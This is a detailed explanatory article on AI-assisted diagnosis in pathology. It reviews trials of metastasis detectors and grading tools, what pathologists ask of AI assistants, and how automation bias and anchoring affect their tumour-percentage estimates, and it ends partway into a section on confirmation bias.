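*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024) reports the CONFIDENT-B trial, which tested AI assistance in routine care. The trial covered 190 consecutive specimens of sentinel nodes, the first nodes that cancer cells reach when they spread from the breast. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the researchers allocated 100 specimens to reading with a commercial metastasis detector from Visiopharm and 90 to reading without it. The allocation was biweekly and not random.

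The detector draws red, orange or yellow outlines according to how suspicious a spot is, so it shows both location and a confidence cue, as LYNA did. According to UMC Utrecht, the hospital that ran the trial, the usual procedure is for a pathologist to read the ordinary slides first. If they find no tumour, the laboratory adds antibody stains to at least five sections per node, at about €25 each, and the pathologist looks again.

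AI can save money here by helping the pathologist find a metastasis before the laboratory makes the extra stains. In the trial, the adjusted risk of needing these stains was 32% lower with AI (confidence interval 12% to 65%). Targeted Oncology's *Less Money and Time for Sentinel Lymph Node Detection With AI* specifies that this reduction was in nodes that contained tumour. The laboratory still stained every node in which the pathologist had found no metastasis.

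That safeguard gives CONFIDENT-B an advantage over Articulate Pro, where pathologists signed the reference diagnosis with the AI output available. In Utrecht, the stain could reveal a tumour that both the pathologist and the software had missed. The safeguard also limits how much the reported gain in sensitivity, "up to 30%", could have benefited patients. The stain would probably have revealed a metastasis missed on the first look in either group, so the AI mostly helped pathologists find it earlier.

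The trial saved about €3,000 in stains, or €30 for each specimen read with AI. At the trial's rate of enrolment, using AI for every specimen would save roughly €8,000 a year before the cost of the software. UMC Utrecht suggests that savings could reach tens of thousands of euros, which seems more realistic for larger laboratories or those that stain every node from the start. Pathologists also spent less time on the slides, and the participants all agreed that AI made the work more enjoyable. The hospital later adopted the system as standard for breast cancer.

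A sister trial used Paige's software to look for cancer in prostate biopsies. As in the other trial, the software pointed to suspicious places. *Prospective clinical implementation of Paige Prostate Detect* reports savings of €1,700 on stains but no clear saving in time. The median was 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Pathologists still described themselves as confident or highly confident in more of their diagnoses with AI (80%) than without it (56%).

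### Newer lymph node studies

Flach, Samuels and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two leaders of the Utrecht trial, compared two commercial tools in *Head-to-Head Comparison of 2 Artificial Intelligence Tools for Detecting Lymph Node Metastases*. They ran the Visiopharm detector and its rival LYDIA on slides from 455 patients with six types of tumour, some of them outside the tools' approved uses. According to Kalykakis and colleagues, some of whom work for LYDIA's maker, LYDIA found 98.7% of micrometastases in that comparison and produced an average of 7.6 false alerts per slide, each of which the pathologist has to look at and dismiss.

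Kalykakis and colleagues also had four experienced pathologists read 105 slides, first unaided and then with LYDIA's heatmap. Sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, and the average time per slide fell from 90 seconds to 61. Judging from the percentages for each size of deposit, the readers detected tumour 30 more times with AI, and 18 of those extra detections were of isolated tumour cells. The software can therefore direct attention to very small targets. But in breast cancer, isolated tumour cells don't change the count of positive nodes, so the clinical gain is probably smaller than the ten-point rise suggests. Because the readers always worked unaided first, they also had more practice by the time they used AI.

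*AI for pathologists* (Vazzano, Challa and colleagues, 2026) found no such improvement with the detector from CONFIDENT-B. Five pathologists and a trainee read 172 slides three times, first with the ordinary stain alone, then with the AI's coloured map, and finally with an antibody stain instead of the map.

| | Ordinary stain only | With AI | With antibody stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases found | 88.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |
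| Slides diagnosed correctly | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| Average time per slide | 54.7 seconds | 42.1 seconds | 26.2 seconds |

Vazzano and colleagues conclude that AI saves time without reducing accuracy, which is a fair reading of the averages. But they also treat the antibody stain's accuracy as comparable because no difference was statistically significant. With only six readers and a correction for three comparisons, the lowest p-value their test could produce was 0.094, however large the difference. The comparison of sensitivity between the stain and AI gave this p-value, which occurs only if all six readers did better with the stain.

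The stain probably did better because it colours the tumour cells themselves. An outline shows the pathologist where to look, but they still have to recognise the cells in the ordinary pink and purple stain. The slides also covered 12 tumour types, but the developers had trained the detector only on metastases from breast and colon cancer, so its outlines may have been less accurate on the others.

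### BRAVE and three kinds of breast specimen

BRAVE, the breast cancer system developed by Xu and colleagues, has one of the largest reader studies of a recent model. Eight pathologists, four with less than five years' experience and four with more, worked on three tasks:

- finding cancer in needle biopsies taken before treatment (100 cases)
- finding cancer in frozen sections, which a laboratory prepares quickly during an operation so that the surgeon can decide what to do next (100 cases)
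- judging whether drug treatment before surgery had removed the cancer completely (39 cases).

Each pathologist read every case with and without AI, in randomised order and four weeks apart, for a total of 3,824 readings. The AI displayed a probability score and a confidence heatmap. Pathologists had up to ten minutes per case for frozen sections, and nobody ran out of time.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each type of case. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, measures agreement among the readers.

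| | Biopsies | Frozen sections | After drug treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy without AI | 0.884 | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| Balanced accuracy with AI | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.918 |
| AI alone | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.878 |
| Reduction in reading time, adjusted | 14.5% | 19.3% | 18.0% |
| Rise in confidence on a ten-point scale, adjusted | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Agreement without AI | 0.556 | 0.592 | 0.534 |
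| Agreement with AI | 0.876 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

Because the order was balanced, practice is unlikely to explain these gains. The gains were larger for the less experienced readers, whose average rose from 0.830 to 0.930, than for the senior readers, whose average rose from 0.940 to 0.971.

BRAVE was right on every biopsy, so this task can't show whether the readers could recognise bad advice. They would have scored 1.000 by copying the software, and their remaining errors came from not following it. On frozen sections, the assisted readers did about as well as the software alone. The clearest evidence that they contributed something of their own is from the treated tumours, where they scored higher than both the software and their own unaided readings. But that was the smallest set, and the improvement only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.048).

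Pathologists also made some new mistakes with AI. On frozen sections, 8.7% of readings went from wrong to right with AI and 2.1% went from right to wrong. For treated tumours, the figures were 8.5% and 2.2%. Some of the new mistakes may have come from following incorrect AI output, although pathologists also change their minds between readings for other reasons.

Readers' confidence rose by about one point in every task, while the gain in balanced accuracy ranged from about five percentage points for treated tumours to nine for biopsies. Confidence rose most on frozen sections, although AI improved accuracy most on biopsies, so the rise in confidence was a poor guide to the gain in accuracy.

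The readers always saw the score and the heatmap together, so their effects cannot be separated. The score alone could have produced the whole improvement on biopsies, since anyone who followed it would have been right every time. The heatmap might have helped readers confirm a small tumour, or it might have added nothing.

### Scoring HER2 and grading kidney cancer

Some breast cancers carry large amounts of HER2, a protein that drugs can target. Pathologists apply an antibody stain and score the tumour from 0 to 3+, based on how strongly the cell membranes stain and in what share of the cells. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic and Prognostic Support in Breast Cancer* describes a reader study of the commercial system Ibex Breast HER2 on 120 slides from four institutions. With AI, agreement between readers rose from 75.0% to 83.7%, and accuracy rose from 85.3% to 88.0%. Agreement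 rose more than accuracy, which can happen when all readers see the same suggestion.

In *A Weakly Supervised Deep Learning Model and Human–Machine Fusion for Accurate Grading* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a trainee and a senior specialist graded 445 kidney cancer slides by the size and shape of the tumour's cell nuclei. Each graded the slides five times unaided, then five times with the software's suggested grade and an attention map. The trainee's accuracy rose from 73.7% to 78.7% and the specialist's from 82.4% to 85.6%, while the software alone reached 77.1%.

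The specialist would have done worse by copying the software, so the improvement suggests they followed it selectively. But both readers had already graded every slide five times before seeing the AI output, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The study also had only two readers, which makes it much weaker evidence than the BRAVE study.

### Search, counting and grading compared

These tasks differ in how directly a pathologist can verify the AI output:

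| Task | Example of AI output | How the pathologist can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | An outline around a possible metastasis | Zoom in, and order a stain if still unsure | Whether there is tumour outside the outlines |
| Counting | "30% of tumour cells are positive", with each cell marked | Look at the marked cells one by one | Whether the software missed cells or mislabelled some that nobody checked |
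| Grading | "Grade 3", with a heatmap | Grade the same tissue again | Whose judgement is right if the two grades differ |

Counting is moderately hard to check because each mark is easy to verify but the total isn't. If a pathologist inspects 20 of 500 marked cells at random and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all 500 could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Inspecting marked cells also doesn't detect the ones the software failed to mark. HER2 scoring is harder to check than a count because the pathologist must also judge how strong the stain is.

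If easy verification makes AI more useful, assistance should remove a larger share of errors in search than in scoring or grading. Most of the results fit:

| Task and study | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Steiner and colleagues | Micrometastases found | 83.3% | 91.2% | 47% |
| Search: Kalykakis and colleagues | Metastases found | 77.3% | 87.3% | 44% |
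| Search: Vazzano and colleagues | Metastases found | 88.7% | 89.1% | 4% |
| Search: BRAVE, biopsies | Balanced accuracy | 88.4% | 97.5% | 78% |
| Search: BRAVE, frozen sections | Balanced accuracy | 90.0% | 95.9% | 59% |
| Search: BRAVE, treated tumours | Balanced accuracy | 87.0% | 91.8% | 37% |
| Scoring: HER2 | Accuracy | 85.3% | 88.0% | 18% |
| Grading: kidney, trainee | Accuracy | 73.7% | 78.7% | 19% |
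| Grading: kidney, specialist | Accuracy | 82.4% | 85.6% | 18% |
| Grading: prostate, Nagpal and colleagues | Agreement with specialists | 69.7% | 75.3% | 18% |

The studies used different measures and readers, so the close match among the last four rows is partly luck. The overall pattern could also arise because the search software was often much better than the unaided readers, while the kidney software was only slightly better than a trainee. A reader can improve a lot by copying excellent software without checking its output. When experts disagree about a grade, some of the "errors" are differences of opinion that no assistant could remove.

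The false outlines in the study by Steiner and colleagues are better evidence that readers verified the software's output, because copying it would have produced wrong diagnoses. The readers recognised the histiocytes (a type of immune cell) or dead fat inside the outlines. However, the macrometastasis they all missed shows that pointing out a tumour isn't enough if its cells are hard to recognise. The study by Vazzano and colleagues suggests that this difficulty can limit the benefit of AI assistance across a whole set of slides.

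The time saved on negative slides is harder to explain by verification. In Steiner and colleagues' study, readers spent 19% less time on these slides with AI. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, six pathologists reduced their median time on them by 29%, from 179 seconds to 128. Negative slides contain no tumour for the software to mark, so the pathologists must have searched the unmarked tissue less thoroughly or stopped sooner. Steiner and colleagues suggest that this depends on trust in the software.

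That trust is safe only if the software rarely misses cancer. Xu and colleagues chose a cut-off for BRAVE that excluded no cancers in their earlier biopsies, then applied it to new patients without letting the results affect care. BRAVE put 76.9% of the cancer-free biopsies in a group that Xu and colleagues say pathologists could safely skip, but 4.7% of the biopsies in that group were malignant.

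## What pathologists say they need from an AI assistant

To decide whether to skip biopsies that software has marked as clear, a pathologist needs to know how often the software misses cancer. Outlines and heatmaps on those biopsies can't show this, because the miss rate has to be measured on many other slides. Pathologists have asked researchers for this kind of background information, as well as evidence about individual cases, control over the software, and help justifying a diagnosis to other people.

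### Knowledge of the system as a whole

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter and colleagues at Google studied what pathologists need to know when they are first introduced to a diagnostic assistant. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know about the software's known strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its designers had built it to do well.

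The pathologists compared using the software to asking a colleague for a second opinion. If they know that a colleague tends to grade high, they can take that into account when the colleague suggests group 3. They wanted to know the software's tendencies for the same reason.

A follow-up by Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sorts the requests into four kinds of information:

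| Information | A question it could answer | How the answer could help |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | How well does the software grade crushed tissue? | The pathologist can give its grade less weight on a crushed biopsy |
| Inputs | Does it use the patient's history? | The pathologist can allow for anything it leaves out |
| Medical point of view | Whose grades did it learn from, and does it tend to grade high or low? | The pathologist can adjust for a known tendency |
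| Design goal | Did the developers put more weight on catching every cancer or on avoiding false alarms? | The pathologist can judge how much an unflagged slide means |

An explanation of one case can't replace this information. Suppose the software assigns group 3 and its overlay marks a cluster of glands as pattern 4. The overlay shows the pathologist where to look, but the glands could be poorly formed or pattern 3 glands sliced at an angle. Unlike the overlay, knowing that the software often confuses the two gives the pathologist a reason to doubt the grade. The pathologist still has to look at the glands, because the software's record can't show whether this cluster is one of its mistakes.

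AI researchers sometimes use "global explanation" to mean an account of how a model works internally. In *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023) use the term this way and consider such explanations mainly useful to developers. That doesn't conflict with the interviews, because a pathologist can learn that software tends to overgrade without learning how it works internally.

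### Turning the requests into training

Google's team used the interviews to write a slide deck for the 20 pathologists in its study of assisted grading, *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*. In that study, the pathologists' agreement with specialists rose by 5.6 percentage points with AI. Cai and colleagues report that some of the pathologists' questions were hard to answer. The pathologists wanted to know how the software handled cribriform glands and damaged tissue, but the team had labelled its images only by Gleason grade and had no figures for these subtypes. The team later added the labels, mostly to improve the model. Different engineers also knew about different odd errors, such as the software marking half of a gland as cancer and the other half as benign.

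Standard performance figures didn't help the pathologists much, because they didn't know how their own record compared with the software's. They found it more useful to start from their own opinion and ask, "If I think this is group 2, how likely am I to be overgrading?"

A pathologist can't work out from the software's overall accuracy how often it is right when it disagrees with them. Suppose a pathologist puts 100 biopsies in group 2, and specialists would put 25 of them in group 1 and the other 75 in group 2. The software assigns group 1 to 20 of those 25 and to eight of the 75. When it disagrees with the pathologist by assigning group 1, it is right 20 times out of 28, or 71% of the time.

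The team's own comparison showed that the software was especially helpful in distinguishing group 1 from group 2. The slide deck therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the software's answer carefully if it was group 1. In feedback after the study, pathologists called this advice the most useful part of the training.

Of the 17 pathologists who gave feedback, nine mentioned the advice and eight didn't. With AI, accuracy rose seven points among those who mentioned it, from 71% to 78%, and three points among the others, from 69% to 72%.

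This is encouraging, but Cai and colleagues thought of the comparison after the study and say it can't establish cause. Pathologists who remember instructions may also use software more carefully, and those who found the advice helpful may have been more likely to remember it. Every pathologist in the study received the training, so the 5.6-point gain reflects both the software and the training.

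The training may also have raised trust in the software overall. Many pathologists said it was important to know that specialists had supplied the reference grades, and one of them might otherwise have been quicker to ignore the software. Knowing this makes a pathologist more willing to follow the software whether it is right or wrong on a given slide. The advice about groups 1 and 2 is more specific, because it identifies when the software is more likely than usual to catch the pathologist's mistake.

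### Evidence for a particular case

Pathologists also need a way to judge the software's answer on the slide in front of them, particularly when they disagree with it. Plass and colleagues argue that heatmaps aren't enough for this. Different methods often give different heatmaps for the same image, and most pathologists have no way of knowing which method the developers used or where it tends to fail. Plass and colleagues want pathologists to be able to ask why the software gave an answer and what would have changed it.

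Explanation interfaces can be judged by their "causability", a term that *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) modelled on "usability". It measures how well an explanation gives an expert causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". By this definition, a display that pathologists like would still score badly if it gave them the wrong idea of what produced the answer or took too long to use.

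A "what if" question could be useful in Gleason grading. Suppose the software scores a biopsy as 3+5, but the pathologist suspects that the "pattern 5" area is only inflammation. The pathologist asks what the score would be without that area, and the software returns 3+4. That would move the biopsy from grade group 4 to grade group 2, so the area is worth a careful look or an extra stain.

Recalculating the software's score without a given area shows how the score depends on that area, but not whether the area is cancer. The result is more reliable if the software adds up outlined areas than if it predicts the score directly from the image, because an image with tissue removed is unlike the images used to train the software.

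Plass and colleagues also want pathologists to be able to correct the software. Their example is Ki-67, a stain that marks dividing cells. The software would mark every tumour cell it had counted as positive, and the pathologist could click on any that were wrong. They want all such information available on request, without slowing the pathologist's main task. Their article is a review and doesn't test whether pathologists make better diagnoses with an interface like this.

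### Control over the display and the search

The simplest control is a button that hides the overlay. Google's prostate viewer had one, which addresses the complaint that coloured tiles cover the tissue the pathologist has to grade. Other tools let pathologists influence what the software does. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of eight pathologists using a tumour-detection tool in which the AI took varying degrees of initiative.

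The most detailed evidence on control comes from a study of image search. Pathologists who are unsure about a case often look for similar images in textbooks or online. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a tool that finds similar images from past patients and shows their diagnoses. Three pathologists helped design it over several months. They wanted to control which similarities counted, because a search might match the inflammation in an image when they cared about one gland.

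SMILY uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of 128 numbers. Images that look alike have similar lists, and the search returns the closest matches. Pathologists can adjust the search in three ways:

- They can crop the image, so that the software searches only for matches to that region.
- They can pick results that look useful. The software averages the lists for those images and searches again from the average.
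- They can move a slider for a concept, such as fused glands, to see more or less of it.

To make the sliders, two pathologists recorded which concepts appeared in 100 images. A simple classifier then found the direction, V, that best separates images with a concept from images without it. If q is the list for the patient's image and s is the slider setting, the software searches from:

q′ = q + sV

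Twelve pathologists tested SMILY on prostate images that other pathologists had disagreed about. Each used SMILY for three images and an ordinary search for another three, in random order. The ordinary search ranked images by similarity and had no controls. The pathologists gave ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Ordinary search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
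| Effort (lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust in its benevolence, roughly whether it serves the user's interests | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". But there was no significant difference in their diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) or their confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7).

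The controls may still have affected accuracy. The pathologists made only 36 diagnoses with each tool, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. The study also didn't test diagnosis without image search, so it can't show whether either tool was better than none.

Besides getting better matches, the pathologists used SMILY's controls to test surprising results, which a fixed heatmap doesn't let them do. One was surprised that SMILY kept returning images of a precancerous condition and began to doubt their own reading. In situations like this, pathologists removed whatever they thought was distorting the results and searched again. If the strange results disappeared, something irrelevant had probably caused them.

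The controls could also mislead pathologists. Some felt reassured when each round of refinement returned more images with the diagnosis they already suspected. But when a pathologist picks examples, the software searches for images similar to their average and ignores the patient's image. Someone who picks two pattern 3 images will probably get more pattern 3 images, even if the patient's tumour is pattern 4. The extra matches mostly result from the pathologist's own choice, so they are weak evidence for the diagnosis.

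One participant worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias and suggest that the software could show alternatives the pathologist hasn't tried. They found no evidence that SMILY made decisions worse, but the study was too small to rule that out.

### Answering for the diagnosis

Pathologists also have to justify their reports to colleagues, treatment meetings and auditors. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, argue that research on explanations usually overlooks this because it focuses on one person using one system. Their evidence comes from breast cancer screening and treatment meetings, not from pathologists reading slides, but the argument applies to pathologists too. A clinician who follows AI advice still has to give their own reasons, so a good explanation is one they can use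 when talking to others.

A heatmap is limited because it looks the same to everyone. If a surgeon doesn't understand a second opinion, the pathologist who gave it can rephrase it or answer questions. Procter and colleagues call an explanation tailored to the listener and the moment "situated". Software would have to recognise what the listener hadn't understood before it could give one.

In *Everyday Diagnostic Work in the Histopathology Lab*, Procter, Rouncefield and colleagues (2024) observed 11 pathologists at two UK laboratories that were trying out AI for prostate biopsies, and carried out 16 interviews. The published comments are mostly about what the pathologists expected from AI, and less about how it worked in practice.

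The pathologists had established ways of handling doubt, such as giving an inconclusive diagnosis or asking for a second opinion. National guidelines also require two pathologists for some diagnoses. These arrangements rely on colleagues having similar training and agreeing on what a careful reading involves. Pathologists can't assume that about software, so they wanted to know whether specialists had helped to develop it, who had validated it and how it would perform on their own laboratory's cases. One pathologist expected that hospitals would need to recheck a sample of cases regularly.

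One pathologist also wanted to know what a flag meant. If it means "this is cancer", a pathologist who thinks the spot is clearly benign may still order a stain or ask a colleague, partly to be able to defend the decision. If it means only "look here", the pathologist can dismiss it and move on. Two systems that flag the same spots could therefore create different amounts of work.

Another concern was that hospitals might use disagreements with the software to judge pathologists. One pathologist wondered whether an appraisal would include the percentage of cases in which the AI "thought that we'd missed something". Such a record could help a laboratory find real errors, but it could also push pathologists to accept advice they think is wrong, because each override would add to the count.

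The interviews also support making explanations optional. Trainees describe every feature they see, while experienced pathologists often leave out the details in easy cases and include them in difficult ones. They would probably want the same from software.

These concerns persist. Procter, Rouncefield and Tolmie followed pathologists trying prostate AI over two years and, in *Some observations on the experience of AI decision support systems*, still treat accountability, transparency and trust as crucial to its adoption. At the workshop behind *Impact of AI in diagnostics and pathology* (2026), by Health Innovation Oxford & Thames Valley and the Centre for Personalised Medicine, participants also raised concerns about uneven trust, training, duplicated work and uncertainty about regulation.

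### Do these requests lead to better decisions?

There are good reasons to treat pathologists as authorities on their own work. They told Google's team that missed tumours worried them far more than false alarms, because a pathologist can dismiss a false alarm but nothing draws attention to a tumour the software has missed. The team adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours. The lymph node study by Steiner and colleagues supports this reasoning, since its readers dismissed every false outline on the negative slides. Pathologists are also responsible for the final report, which is a reason to tell them who validated the software even if knowing this never changes a diagnosis.

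But pathologists are less reliable judges of whether a tool has improved their work. Only two of the 14 readers in the study by Bulten and colleagues thought AI had improved their grading, although the group's median agreement with specialists rose. With SMILY, pathologists' preference and trust rose sharply, but accuracy didn't measurably change. These errors run in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that pathologists are always too generous or always too harsh.

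Pathologists may also leave out something important when asked what they need. Google's participants asked about the software's weaknesses, but they didn't know which cases they tended to get wrong themselves. The advice they valued most came from combining their request with data on both the software's weaknesses and their own, so an interview alone wouldn't have produced it.

Some requests conflict. One pathologist in the 2024 study by Procter and colleagues wanted software to pick up everything suspicious, but didn't want to spend time on clearly benign areas. For any given model, a lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more benign tissue. Developers can improve the model, but they still have to choose between missed cancers and false alarms.

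The benefit of a requested feature also depends on how well the software performs. In the same study, one pathologist hoped AI could write routine prostate reports. *Formative Usability Testing of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology* (Alvarado, Magee and Treanor, 2025) tested a similar idea for skin cancer. Twelve pathologists from seven UK hospitals thought aloud while completing a report that the software had partly filled in. The software was meant to make reporting faster, but its mistakes added tasks and made it hard to judge whether pathologists would accept it. This was a first version, so a more accurate one might still save time.

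Kalra and Johnston (2026), in *Assessing Digital Readiness in Diagnostic and Clinical Pathology*, note that researchers have paid much less attention to how pathologists work with AI than to the algorithms. Google's training material would be a good first thing to study, because it is cheap to provide and easy to withhold. Researchers could give every pathologist the same software but give the training to only a random half of them, then compare how often each group follows the software when it is right and when it is wrong.

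## What pathologists do when the AI is wrong

To find out what pathologists do when the AI is wrong, researchers need each pathologist's judgement of the case before seeing the AI output, the output itself, and the pathologist's judgement afterwards. Studies that compare only average accuracy with and without AI can hide how often wrong advice misleads pathologists, because the cases they correct with AI help can offset those errors.

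### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it properly. It can lead to errors of commission, where a pathologist adopts a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where a pathologist overlooks something because the software didn't flag it. The strictest measure counts only cases in which a pathologist answered correctly without the AI, then changed to a wrong answer after seeing its incorrect advice.

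Anchoring is the pull of a number or suggestion on a later judgement. Researchers measure it by how far the judgement moves towards the suggestion, whether or not the move turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. With AI, it can take the form of false confirmation, where the pathologist makes a mistake, the software makes a similar one, and the agreement makes the pathologist more likely to keep the wrong answer.

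Anchoring is easiest to measure when the answer is a number, as when pathologists estimate tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a piece of tissue that are cancerous. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few cancer cells can give a false negative. For direct DNA sequencing, the usual minimum is 25%.

The standard measure of anchoring is the weight of advice:

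weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20%, the AI output is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5, so the pathologist has moved halfway to the AI's figure. The estimate is now above the 25% threshold, so the laboratory may sequence a sample that contains too little tumour, and the patient's doctors may rely on a result that missed a mutation.

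The three biases can occur separately. In each of these examples, the true figure is 20%:

| | First estimate | AI | Final estimate | Weight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias in the strict sense | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 | A correct threshold judgement became wrong |
| Anchoring without harm | 12% | 18% | 15% | 0.5 | The estimate moved closer to the truth |
| False confirmation | 32% | 36% | 35% | 0.75 | A wrong judgement stayed wrong |

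A count of overturned correct judgements would include only the first example. The third would escape it because the pathologist was already wrong.

Giving the software's advice some weight isn't a bias in itself. If the pathologist and the software are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best policy is to move halfway toward the software's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. In studies of advice from other people, the average weight is only about 0.3, so people usually give advice too little weight. The problem is when pathologists give bad advice nearly as much weight as good advice.

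The formula also has some practical problems. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone moves away from the advice or past it. Researchers therefore often use a version that stays within the range:

relative reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This version ignores the direction of the change. If the first estimate is 20%, the advice is 40% and the final estimate is 10%, the pathologist has moved away from the AI's advice. The original weight is −0.5, but relative reliance is 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25, which looks like mild agreement.

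### An experiment with tumour cell percentages

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues report what they call the first study to measure automation bias in this field. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. Each estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images of breast and bowel cancer, first alone and then with AI at least two weeks later.

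The software was a real cell detector the researchers had trained on one of the three image collections in the study. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants saw its percentage next to the image, along with a typical example of a cell it had classified as tumour and one it had classified as normal. They could also switch on coloured dots that marked every cell it had detected.

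The average error fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had unlimited time. But the AI didn't similarly help them judge which side of the 25% threshold was correct. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a wrong judgement in 29 of these and overturned a correct one in 38.

Both results can be true because a large improvement may leave an estimate on the same side of the threshold, while a small error can move one across it. Suppose one image is really 60% tumour, and a pathologist's estimate improves from 80% to 65% with AI. Another is really 20% tumour, and the estimate rises from 20% to 30% with AI, crossing the threshold. The average error falls from 10 points to 7.5, but the only threshold judgement that changed is now wrong.

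The 38 overturned judgements are 7% of all 560 assisted readings and 57% of the 67 switches. A hospital that wants to know how many samples might be affected by this kind of error needs the first figure. The second is the share of switches that were mistakes, so it would matter more to a pathologist about to switch because of the AI.

Neither figure measures how often participants resisted wrong advice. That rate depends on how many times they were right on their own and the AI was wrong. Participants followed the AI in 38% of those cases if there were 100 of them, or 19% if there were 200.

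The 7% also depends on how often the software is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues point out that it falls within the 6% to 11% range found in other areas of medicine. But the same participants would probably have had a lower rate with software that made half as many errors, even if they were no more careful. So the match is weak evidence that pathologists are as easy to mislead as other doctors.

### How much of the change came from the AI

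Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Stuck on Suggestions* to measure anchoring. Their model predicted each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI output. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI output 0.44, so the two had nearly equal influence in the model.

They then separated good advice from bad. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants apparently discounted bad advice but did not manage to ignore it.

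These weights probably overstate the AI's effect, because nobody made a second set of estimates without it, and people rarely give the same estimate twice. Suppose an image is 40% tumour, a pathologist first estimates 60%, and the AI output is 45%. Two weeks later, the pathologist might estimate 45% without paying any attention to the AI. The formula would still give a weight of 1, as if the pathologist had adopted the advice completely.

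This problem is worst for the comparison between good and bad advice. The AI's estimate is most likely to be better than a pathologist's first estimate when the first estimate was unusually far off, and a second look would tend to improve such an estimate anyway. That improvement would look like following good advice, so some of the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 could have appeared even if the pathologists hadn't seen the AI's output.

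The same applies to the 38 overturned judgements. A participant who estimated 23% the first time might say 27% the second time for no particular reason, and if the AI's estimate was also above 25%, the study would count this as automation bias. Participants also had more practice by the time they used AI, which could partly explain the fall in average error. A control group that estimated twice without AI would show how much of each effect was due to the AI.

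More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Relative reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or 0.18 between people with less than five years' experience and those with more than 15. However, only two participants were in the lowest group. People who had been confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

By contrast, higher confidence during the assisted reading accompanied greater reliance on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that reassurance from the AI makes people rely on it more. Reliance could also raise confidence, since a pathologist who ends up close to the AI's number may feel confident because the two agree.

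### What time pressure changed

Half the readings in each round had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

Time pressure didn't change how often participants overturned a correct judgement. It happened in 19 of 280 assisted readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the final estimates in those cases were further off under time pressure, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without the countdown.

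Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. This is plausible, but the eight-point difference could easily have arisen by chance, since each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of about 21 and 17 points.

The evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general is stronger because it comes from nearly all the assisted readings. Average relative reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant, and the AI's weight in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Some of these increases could again come from ordinary variation, since hurried first estimates were less accurate and so had more room to improve on a second look.

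Under time pressure, participants' average error was 12.2 points with AI and 15.3 without it. Pathologists who have little time may do better by relying more heavily on decent software than by trusting a rushed estimate, but they then have less protection when the software is badly wrong.

A countdown for each image is also an odd way to simulate a busy laboratory. Pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, and they can choose how to divide their time. They might hurry through the easy cases and slow down when the AI output looks strange, which the timed half of the experiment didn't allow.

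### When the AI and the pathologist make the same mistake

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias in what appears to be the same experiment, with 28 participants and the same design. Their results therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence that AI misleads pathologists.

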